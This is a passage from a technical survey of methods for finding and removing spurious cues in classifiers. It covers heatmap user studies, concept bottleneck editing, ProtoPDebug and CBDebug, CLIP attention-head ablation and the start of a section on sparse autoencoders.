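The same study asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the median rating was 2 for the model with the spurious cue and 4 for a sound one. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected,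 yet some still recommended it. They rejected models with other faults, such as wrong training labels, more firmly, mainly because those models' predictions were wrong. A model that uses a shortcut may not make such errors while the shortcut still works.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), the researchers turned to cues that nobody suspects. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class. To verify that a network $f$ relied on the cue, they measured how often adding it changed the prediction to that class, $j$:

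$$\text{spurious score} = P\big[f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big].$$

They called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85, and clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

When the images contained the cue, the faulty networks' heatmaps for bone age (a child's stage of growth, estimated from the hand) had a similarity of 0.65–0.81 to an ideal map of the tag. The similarity for the blur was only 0.13–0.21, but this is less certain because another table in the appendix gives 0.49–0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

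Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown cue by comparing heatmaps of faulty and clean networks on images without the cue. They concluded that these heatmaps would not reliably reveal the fault. For three of the four methods, the two networks' bone-age heatmaps were not very similar, with a similarity of 0.35–0.39 for the tag. But a developer has no clean network for comparison, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. The simulation is strict, because a developer could come across tagged images in her own training data, though she would still have to look at the right images and notice the tag.

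TCAV, a method that measures how a class score responds to a concept, has a similar limitation because the user must supply example images of the concept. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, its scores did not differ significantly between faulty and clean networks.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. But even if explanations of faulty and clean models differ measurably, a person may not notice the difference or be able to interpret it.

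### False alarms on clean models

A heatmap can also highlight a cue that the model does not use. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images, gave them to faulty and clean networks, and compared both sets of heatmaps with the ideal map of the tag:

| Heatmap method | Bone age, faulty | Bone age, clean | Dog breeds, faulty | Dog breeds, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
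| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the clean networks than in the faulty ones. Perhaps the tag's sharp edges activate filters the network uses for other purposes, much as Viviano and colleagues suggested for the shoulder in chest X-rays. TCAV was less prone to false alarms, but only someone who already suspects the tag would test for it.

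The study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told some of them about potential spurious cues and left the others uninformed. The table gives the median recommendation for a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Shown with the predictions | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
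|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who had not been told about the cues, every type of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. The explanations made these participants more cautious, but no group of them clearly rejected the model. Among participants who had been told, only the group shown TCAV scores clearly rejected it, and those who saw only predictions still gave it a median of 4. An internal fix requires someone to identify the cue, not just doubt a model.

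### When heatmaps help

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people learn a model's rule. They assigned each of 1,150 crowd workers to one task and one type of explanation. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new images. The heatmaps appeared only during study, so they could not reveal the test answers.

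One comparison group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the model, in case any map at all made people pay more attention. The scores below are accuracy relative to the group without heatmaps, combined over the three sessions:

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
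| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

On the husky task, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped participants predict the model's answers. By the last session, participants who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted them with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for those without heatmaps. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so recognizing the animal did not help participants predict them. This study is better evidence than the original husky experiment because it has comparison groups and measures what people learned instead of how much they trusted the model.

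No method helped people with the fox task. Colin and colleagues checked whether the heatmaps for that task described the model less accurately, by measuring how much its output fell when they removed the highlighted pixels. Accuracy did not explain the difference between tasks. The similarity between the two classes' highlighted regions predicted failure better. If heatmaps highlight the ears in both fox classes, people still don't know whether the model responds to the ears' width, shape or something else.

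### The right place and the wrong property

Heatmaps can also fail to reveal a spurious cue on the object itself, such as a difference in exposure between two hospitals' X-rays. If brightness predicts malignancy in a set of skin photographs, a classifier that uses brightness and one that uses the lesion's texture may both produce heatmaps centred on the lesion, and a doctor would probably approve of either.

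A lesion of two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$, is enough to show how this happens. Compare two classifiers with the outputs

$$f = x_1 + x_2, \qquad g = x_1 - x_2.$$

The output $f$ depends on overall brightness, and $g$ on the contrast between the pixels. Both have a derivative with absolute value 1 at each pixel, so heatmaps of absolute gradients are identical. With a mask over the lesion, the sum of squared gradients is also 2 for both, so a penalty on it would penalize reliance on brightness and texture equally. Editing the image does distinguish them, because brightening both pixels by $d$ changes $f$ by $2d$ and leaves $g$ unchanged.

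### Explanations made of other examples

Concept images address this ambiguity by showing other pictures that activate the model in a similar way. If the pictures differ in everything except brightness, the model probably uses brightness. But people have to notice what the pictures share and understand that a shared irrelevant property is a bad sign.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested this with 59 people and a simulated AI that classified photographs of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Each decision came with five concept images that either kept or varied the person's distance from the tracks, direction, action and background. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity might mean the AI would fail on other images.

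Participants gave higher ratings when a relevant property stayed the same in the concept images. For distance, the average rating was 60.1 out of 100 when it stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. For the background, which was irrelevant, the averages were 55.0 and 53.6, which did not differ significantly. Forty participants were nearly indifferent to whether the background varied, 14 preferred it to stay the same, and five preferred it to vary. The participants were not railway experts and nobody had told them that the background was irrelevant, but a developer facing an unknown cue would not have been told either.

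Other work tries to make the cue easier to name. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) looks for concepts that recur in explanations across a class of recordings. In datasets with controlled correlations, this revealed a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. A person reviewing the concepts still has to decide that laughter is the wrong reason. Enouen and Galhotra make this decision easier in their debugging sessions, where the instructions describe the wolf-and-snow shortcut before participants look at any concepts.

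### Language models as inspectors

Language models that accept images could inspect far more explanations than people can. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored Grad-CAM heatmaps from 0 to 5 for how well they covered the correct object. On 200 images, the models' scores correlated with the researchers' at 0.41 to 0.54, depending on the model and how the heatmap was displayed. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may agree with people more closely. But even when a heatmap scores 5, the classifier could still be relying on a spurious cue on the object itself, such as brightness.

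In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rate the sparse features of a chest X-ray model to find spurious concepts. Penalizing the model's reliance on the spurious features raised worst-group accuracy to its ceiling on data in which the cue and the diagnosis were confounded. The agents' prompt lists the kinds of cue to look for, so the study tests whether agents can recognize known types of cue, not whether they can discover unexpected ones.

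An agent can also misinterpret a feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) criticizes most automated tools for describing a feature without testing the description. Its own agents write matched pairs of prompts, check whether the feature responds as their description predicts, and revise the description if it doesn't. For a suspected gender feature, the two prompts might differ only in a pronoun. This kind of test would also be useful for checking the human judgments SHIFT depends on.

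### Masks drawn from explanations

A heatmap is a reasonable starting point for a mask when a developer already suspects a visible cue that is separate from the object, such as a tag or snow. The developer should then check that the model uses the cue, because heatmaps from the clean dog-breed networks also highlighted the tag. The spurious score can check this without new labels.

A developer who can add the tag to test images can also fix the data by adding it to training images from every class. A mask is more useful when the cue, such as the snow around a wolf, is easier to outline than to edit convincingly.

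The studies give little support for masking whatever a heatmap highlights when nobody suspects a cue. The model may hardly use the highlighted region, or the region may contain the core feature, and penalizing it could then make the classifier worse. If the cue is a property of the object itself, such as brightness, no mask can separate it from the object. Repairing the classifier then requires changing that property in the images or acting on a part of the model that represents it separately.

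## Debugging concept bottleneck models with user feedback

A concept bottleneck model gives each property, such as "yellow breast" or "beach", a separate score. Someone who wants the classifier to ignore beaches can, in principle, delete the "beach" score.

### How the architecture works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the classifier as two functions:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

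The scorer $g$ maps an image $x$ to $k$ concept scores, and $f$, often a single linear layer, maps the scores to a label. "Concept Bottleneck Models" builds $g$ from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to $k$ units and training each unit to match a concept that people have labelled. The paper tests this on knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes. The best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models predicted arthritis severity about as well as the standard network or slightly better.

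There are three ways to train the two parts. An independent bottleneck trains $f$ on the true concept labels. A sequential one trains $g$ first and then trains $f$ on its predicted scores. A joint one trains both together, minimizing the error on the label plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts. With a small $\lambda$, the scores can match the concepts less closely if this reduces the error on the label.

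A concept bottleneck can reduce a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue even if nobody edits the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background (robins might always appear against the sky, for example) and reassigned the backgrounds in the test set. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the three bottleneck models misclassified 48.2% to 49.6%. Background and species always match in the training set, so the species labels alone don't show whether to rely on the bird or the background. The concept labels add information that helps separate them. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appears on many backgrounds and no single background predicts it.

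The protection was partial. The scorers got about 7% of the concepts wrong, roughly twice their error on the original photographs, which suggests that some concept scores depended on the background. Koh and colleagues also warn that an arbitrary set of concepts may not make a classifier more robust. If there were only two classes, a concept found in just one of them would be as closely tied to the background as the label is.

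### Correcting one prediction or deleting a concept

If the scorer mistakes a smudge on an X-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can overwrite that score, and $f$ then recomputes the diagnosis. On the knee X-rays, replacing two of the ten concept scores with their true values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade, on a scale from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues used the dataset's labels in place of a radiologist's corrections, so the result assumes a radiologist who makes no mistakes.

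This kind of correction affects one image. If a bird classifier relies on "beach", the beach score may be perfectly correct, and a user would have to override it on every photograph. Deleting the concept changes the classifier for all inputs. With a linear $f$, it means setting the concept's weight to zero:

$$\hat y = \sum_j w_j \hat c_j + b, \qquad w_{\text{beach}} \leftarrow 0.$$

Most datasets have no concept labels, and people who label concepts are unlikely to label the spurious ones. Research on deleting concepts has therefore focused on two kinds of concept bottleneck model that don't need concept labels for every training image. One uses a vision-language model to score named concepts, and the other learns image patches as its concepts.

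### Pruning named concepts

A vision-language model such as CLIP converts images and phrases into vectors in the same space. In *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a concept's score is the dot product of the image's vector and the normalized vector of the phrase naming the concept. A user can therefore add a concept by typing its name, provided that CLIP recognizes it.

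Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used such scores to turn existing networks into bottlenecks. They kept each network fixed and trained only a sparse linear layer on top. When they had example images of a concept, they could instead fit its direction with a linear classifier, which gives a concept activation vector like those Anders and colleagues used.

They tested deletion on ten scenarios from MetaShift, separate from the cat-and-dog task described earlier. In one, every training picture of a table contained a dog, but the test pictures of tables did not. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. In a second version, they also scaled up the remaining positive weights to keep the total the same, because a class that loses a large weight is otherwise at a disadvantage. For example, if "dog" had a weight of 4 and the other positive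 weights added up to 6, they would multiply the others by 10/6.

| Edit | Bottleneck | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Delete the concept | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Delete and rescale | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tune on test-like data | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Deletion with rescaling achieved a little under half the gain of fine-tuning on data without the cue. It needed no new images, but fine-tuning was clearly better when images without the cue were available.

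The hybrid in the last column adds a second classifier that takes the network's full internal vector as input, to make up for concepts missing from the list. Its gains are smaller, probably because that vector contains information about dogs that no one can delete by name. Shang and colleagues also supplement an incomplete list with unnamed directions, but they then convert these into named concepts one at a time. They designed this to improve accuracy, though it would also give users named concepts to inspect.

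Yuksekgonul and colleagues then asked 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers to choose which concepts to delete. For each of nine scenarios, participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, such as "keyboard" when every keyboard in the training data had appeared with a cat. They did not know the spurious cue or the model's accuracy. On average they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds, and accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of the ten concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the gain came from the participants' judgements. An algorithm that used test data to choose the best deletions reached 74.0%, and fine-tuning reached 82.4%.

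This result is much better than most of the heatmap studies', probably because "cat" is an obviously wrong reason to call something a keyboard. But the figures cover only the affected class, so it's unclear whether the deletions reduced accuracy on other classes.

### Forgetting prototype patches

A prototype network learns its concepts, called prototypes, as small image patches. It measures the similarity between each prototype $p$ and every part $q$ of an image's internal representation, for example with $\exp(-\gamma\lVert p-q\rVert^2)$. It then keeps each prototype's highest score and computes a weighted sum of these scores for each class. To explain a concept, the software shows the training patches that match it best.

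Deleting a prototype and continuing to train may simply lead the network to learn the same patch again. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, proposed ProtoPDebug to prevent this. A user looks at each prototype and marks the bad ones. The software stores the marked patches in a set $\mathcal F_y$ for each class $y$ and adds a forgetting loss during further training:

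$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\;\max_{p \in \mathcal P^y,\; f \in \mathcal F_y} \operatorname{act}(p, f).$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $\mathcal P^y$ contains the prototypes for class $y$, and $\operatorname{act}$ is the similarity. The loss is large if any prototype resembles a forbidden patch. A second loss encourages prototypes to stay close to patches the user has approved. Each class has its own sets of forbidden and approved patches, so a user can forbid snow as evidence for "wolf" and still allow it for another class.

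In a test with five bird species, the researchers put a coloured square at a random position in every training image of three species. ProtoPDebug needed only one marked example of each square to match a network trained without squares. A competing method that penalizes prototypes for matching anything outside a mask did not fully recover, even with a mask for every training image. Unlike a mask, which applies to one image, a marked patch applies wherever the square appears.

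Bontempelli and colleagues also tested natural backgrounds, using five species for which the background mattered a great deal. New cues replaced the ones the user rejected. For example, after the user rejected tree branches as evidence for one species, the network learned to use a chain that also appeared in that species' photographs. After two rounds of correction, the user accepted all the prototypes, and the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had risen from 0.56 to 0.62.

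On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect COVID-19 and the test images came from other collections, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over several rounds. If the score is F1 for the COVID class, 0.54 is only slightly above the 0.51 that a classifier would get by calling every image positive, because 597 of the 1,744 test images were positive.

### Concept leakage

Deleting a concept removes the cue only if the other scores don't also carry it. Extra information in a concept score is called leakage, and it caused the incomplete repair in the earlier Gaussian example. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that learned concept representations contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, and that natural countermeasures only partly work.

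Leakage is possible because the scores are usually probabilities or other real numbers, not yes-or-no answers. Suppose a scorer gives "hooked beak" a probability of 0.92 for a hooked beak over water and 0.88 for the same beak over land. Both scores round to yes. But a final layer that computes $100 \times (\text{score} - 0.90)$ gets +2 over water and −2 over land, enough to move the predicted probability of "waterbird" from 12% over land to 88% over water. A penalty on large weights discourages this solution, but fifty concepts that each leak as much would have the same effect with weights of only 2. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that soft scores allow high label accuracy even when the concepts themselves are uninformative.

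Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage partly to an insufficient set of concepts. If the list has no concept for a bird's body shape, training can improve accuracy by encoding body shape in the score for "hooked beak". They note that training the final layer on predicted concept probabilities instead of true concepts improves the label predictions, but makes the concepts less accurate and harder to correct.

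*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{ACC}_f - \text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\, 0),$$

where $\text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}}$ is the best accuracy anyone could get from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow 80% and the classifier reaches 90%, the extra ten points must come from something else in the scores. For someone removing a spurious feature, this measure has a gap. A model that scores below the optimum can still leak the background, and $\Lambda$ would be zero. The paper's remedy is to specify in advance which concepts may influence one another and the label.

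Another sign of leakage is that correcting a concept makes the prediction worse, because the true value overwrites information that the final layer was using. Koh and colleagues saw this in a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, whose error rose slightly when they replaced its concept scores with the true values. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy dipped partway through a series of corrections in joint models with real-valued scores, but improved with every correction in models trained with a penalty on excess information in the concepts.

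*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against treating all leakage as a fault, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also regards some of it as benign. Leaked information about body shape may well improve a bird classifier, but leaked information about a beach in the background is harmful. Neither appears on the list of concepts that a user inspects.

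### Turning marked concepts into weights

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, deletes the concepts the user marked. It also uses the old scores for those concepts to find which training images contain the cue, then reweights and alters the images before retraining. Nobody has to label images, and for a text-based model, a user gives perhaps 10 to 30 verdicts instead of 4,795 background labels.

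The first step runs every training image through the original scorer and records its scores $v_i$ for the marked concepts. The second step uses permutation weighting, which chooses weights that make these scores independent of the labels. The software makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the labels $y$, so that any link between label and cue disappears. It then trains a classifier $\eta$ to estimate the probability that a pair $(y, v)$ came from the shuffled copy, and gives each image the weight

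$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i, v_i)}.$$

If the classifier is perfect and the two copies are the same size, this ratio equals $p(y)\,p(v)/p(y,v)$, which is the frequency the pair would have if $y$ and $v$ were independent, divided by its actual frequency.

In a hypothetical set of 100 images, half show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and each image is marked for a single concept, whether water is present. Water appears in 45 of the waterbird images and 5 of the landbird images. Shuffling the labels would leave, on average, 25 images in each of the four combinations of bird type and water.

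| Cell | Images | After shuffling | $\eta$ | Weight $u$ | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | 45 | 25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |
| Waterbird, no water | 5 | 25 | 0.83 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbird, water | 5 | 25 | 0.83 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbird, no water | 45 | 25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |

For the common cells, $\eta = 25/(25+45)$ and $u = 25/45$. For the rare cells, $\eta = 25/(25+5)$ and $u = 25/5$. After weighting, water no longer predicts the label.

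Now suppose the conflicting cells are empty and the other two hold 50 images each. Shuffling still puts 25 in each cell, so every real image gets a weight of 25/50, or 0.5. Equal weights have no effect, and no image gets the large weights that the formula assigns to the empty cells. Real concept scores vary from image to image, so the weights would vary a little, but the conflicting cells would still have no images.

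Errors in the concept scores also make the weights less accurate. With perfect background labels, making bird type independent of background on Waterbirds would require a weight of about 14.7 for each waterbird on land and 5.2 for each landbird on water. Enouen and Galhotra report average weights of 7.1 and 2.9 for one randomly chosen user. With these weights, the share of birds on land rises from 5% to about 39% for waterbirds and falls from 95% to about 88% for landbirds, which removes much of the correlation but leaves a good deal of it.

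The third step alters images with low weights, which are the ones that fit the bias:

$$p_{\text{aug}}(x_i) = \left(\frac{u_{\max}-u_i}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

In the example with 45 and 5 images, this probability is 1 for the common cells and 0 for the rare ones. A larger $\gamma$ limits the changes to the images with the lowest weights, and Enouen and Galhotra mostly use 2. If the model has patch concepts, the software pastes patches of marked concepts into the image. If it has named concepts, the software blends the image with a picture of a marked concept in a three-to-one ratio. The image keeps its label in both cases.

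Comparing CBDebug with simple deletion therefore tests whether a user's judgements are more useful for correcting the data or for editing the model.

### Six debugging sessions

Enouen and Galhotra asked six computer science graduate students to mark spurious concepts in two kinds of bottleneck: the post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which has named concepts, and PIP-Net, a prototype network. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with the standard deviation across three training runs for the original model and across the six sessions for the rest.

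| Method | Post-hoc model | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 71.9% ± 2.7 |
| Removal only | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 74.4% ± 2.2 |
| Removal and plain retraining | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 72.5% ± 1.0 |
| ProtoPDebug | – | 71.6% ± 1.9 |
| Reweighting only | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 74.2% ± 4.8 |
| Augmentation only | 25.9% ± 11.4 | 75.5% ± 2.9 |
| CBDebug | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 79.4% ± 4.3 |

For the post-hoc model, using the feedback only to delete concepts made the classifier worse, while also using it to set the weights roughly doubled worst-group accuracy. Nearly all of this gain came from reweighting. The full method's average is slightly lower than reweighting alone, but the difference is far smaller than the spread. For PIP-Net, neither reweighting nor augmentation had much effect alone, but combining them gained 7.5 points.

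The spread makes the size of the gains uncertain, as Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge. Two users also debugged each of the three trained models, so the six sessions are not fully independent. The choice of model mattered more than the debugging, since PIP-Net without debugging had higher worst-group accuracy than the post-hoc model after CBDebug.

On the cat-and-dog version of MetaShift, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3% for the post-hoc model and from 52.4% to 57.3% for PIP-Net. Removal alone again lowered the post-hoc model's accuracy, this time to 73.9%, and slightly raised PIP-Net's.

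ProtoPDebug did not improve PIP-Net on either dataset, although it had completely repaired the classifier for bird images with coloured squares. Each square looked the same in every image, so forbidding one patch could cover every copy of it. Patches of forest or sea vary much more, and forbidding a few examples may leave many similar patches that the model can still use. PIP-Net also has far more concepts than the ten prototypes in the earlier experiment.

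### Why removal helped one model and hurt the other

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the number of concepts explains the difference. The post-hoc model used roughly 10 to 30 concepts, and PIP-Net used 100 to 200. They argue that, with so few concepts, the post-hoc model relied on the background instead of features of the birds, so it had little left to classify with once a user deleted "beach" and "sea".

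This is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways. The post-hoc model uses named concepts while PIP-Net uses image patches, and further training updated all of PIP-Net but only the final layer of the post-hoc model. Varying the number of concepts within one kind of model would be a better test.

A shifted threshold, as in the Gaussian example, could also be part of the explanation, because deleting several concepts that count as evidence for "waterbird" lowers that class's score on most images. The post-hoc model's average accuracy after removal had a standard deviation of 18.8 points, as might happen if some deletions pushed the model strongly towards one class. A shifted threshold would also explain why Yuksekgonul and colleagues gained much more when they rescaled the remaining weights.

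The users also agreed much less about named concepts than about image patches. On Waterbirds, pairs of users who judged the same model agreed 97.9% of the time for PIP-Net but 51.4% for the post-hoc model. People can easily see that a patch of bamboo is not part of a bird, but they might reasonably disagree about a phrase such as "tree-clinging-like body". Some of the spread in the post-hoc results may therefore come from the users and not the method.

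### Concepts that crept back

Plain retraining improved the post-hoc model's worst group on Waterbirds only slightly, because the model switched to other background concepts. Its strongest concepts for waterbirds had included "beach", "sea" and "lake". After users deleted the background concepts and the researchers retrained the final layer on the same biased data, "water" replaced them. For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase", a sign of an indoor scene, among the strongest concepts for cats.

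This problem differs from leakage because the replacements are named concepts that are plainly spurious. The model draws its concepts from a bank of hundreds, and users had judged only the ones in use. A second round of review, as in ProtoPDebug, would let users reject "water". Someone could instead review the entire bank before training, but that would require many more judgments.

After CBDebug, the strongest concepts on Waterbirds were all features of birds, such as "orange wings" and "hawk-like body". The result on CelebA was less convincing. "Male face" was no longer among the strongest concepts for dark hair, and "dark color" had appeared, but "granite", "mirror" and "house" had appeared too.

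*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids retraining, which is useful for large models, by estimating what the parameters would have been if a concept had been absent from the start. But a perfect estimate would reproduce a model trained on the same biased data without "sea", and that model might well use "water" instead.

### Replacing the user with a language model

Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5-turbo mark the concepts of the post-hoc model, which let them test on two more datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy, except for the ISIC skin images, for which it shows AUROC as a percentage.

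| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 | 84.5 | 8.7 | 39.3 |
| Removal only | 2.5 | 79.6 | 6.5 | 41.7 |
| Removal and plain retraining | 38.0 | 83.0 | 22.2 | 37.7 |
| Reweighting only | 61.9 | 84.1 | 53.3 | 52.6 |
| CBDebug | 58.3 | 87.5 | 51.3 | 58.0 |

The language model deleted more concepts than the students did, but CBDebug worked about as well with its feedback as with the students'. The large gain on CelebA came with a drop in average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. On ISIC, the original model ranked malignant and benign images worse than chance (50), and the repaired model was only slightly better than chance, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points. The repair did not produce a usable diagnostic model, though it may have reduced the influence of rulers and patches.

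GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023, and current models would probably follow the instructions more reliably. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) uses a model that accepts images as well as text to guide corrections to the weights of automatically discovered concepts.

A better model would not remove the limits in the instructions. The prompt defines a concept as spurious if it is not a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label only because of bias in the data. That rule works for "beach" and "bookcase", but it would not exclude a spurious cue on the object itself, such as the brightness of a skin lesion. CBDebug also applies each verdict to the whole task, so users cannot make snow count for one animal but not for another, which ProtoPDebug allows.

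## Ablating gender features in a profession classifier

A concept bottleneck has a list of concepts, chosen by its designers, that a person can read and delete. An ordinary network has no such list, so deleting gender from it requires first finding a part that represents gender and little else. Researchers have looked for such parts among attention heads, single neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

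### Attention heads in CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, worked with attention heads, the units of a transformer network that gather information from different parts of the input. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of phrases that name the classes. In the transformer versions of CLIP, the image's vector is a sum:

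$$M(I) = \sum_{l,h} c^{l,h}(I) + r(I).$$

Here $c^{l,h}(I)$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds directly to the vector for image $I$, and $r(I)$ is the sum of all other contributions. Each head's contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so a researcher can check which phrases it resembles.

Most of the important direct contributions come from the last four attention layers, which contain 64 heads in the ViT-L version of CLIP. To label these heads, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It searches 3,498 ChatGPT-generated image descriptions for the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output across many images. It then removes that direction and searches again, building a list of descriptions for the head. One head's list began with "Urban park greenery" and "Cozy home interior", and another's consisted of shapes. Some heads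 had no clear theme.

They then applied the labels to Waterbirds. They picked out the heads whose descriptions concerned places, replaced those heads' direct contributions with their averages, and classified the birds without any training. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best trial. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| CLIP version | Original | Random heads, best trial | Location heads |
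|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

ViT-L's worst-group accuracy rose by 25 points, a large gain, but the best of five random trials gained ten. Although reporting the best trial favours the random baseline, a rise in worst-group accuracy alone does not show that the ablated heads encoded the background. ViT-H gained only six points and still misclassified more than half of its worst group.

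*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) repeated the test on six image models and reported accuracy for all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose in every model. In CLIP, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.6% on waterbirds over land and from 53.4% to 74.4% on landbirds over water. It fell on the matching backgrounds, from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds. Some of that loss is to be expected when a helpful cue is removed. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) separates the heads that represent the label from those that represent the cue, and on Waterbirds most of the label heads have text descriptions about species.

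CLIP learned to associate birds with backgrounds during its original training, not from Waterbirds, so these experiments show that ablation can weaken an association the model already had. They don't test a classifier trained on an ambiguous dataset. Marks and colleagues later did that, ablating units smaller than attention heads.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. Neurons are an obvious choice of unit because finding them takes no extra training, but most respond to a mixture of unrelated things. One neuron with a large effect on the profession classifier was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any word in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. Marks and colleagues could not tell whether it was more related to gender or to profession.

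An invented example shows how such mixtures arise and why they make ablation risky. Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three properties, each as a direction:

$$v_{\text{nurse}} = (1,\,0), \qquad v_{\text{she}} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad v_{\text{university}} = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The second neuron is positive for "she" and negative for "university", so it might look like the gender neuron. Setting it to zero gives both words the activation $(-0.5, 0)$. This leaves part of the gender cue in place and makes it indistinguishable from a sign of being a professor. Subtracting the direction $v_{\text{she}}$ whenever it is active would remove the cue and leave the other two properties unchanged, but this requires knowing the three directions.

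### Decomposing an activation

A sparse autoencoder estimates such directions from unlabelled text. It splits an activation $x$ into three parts:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

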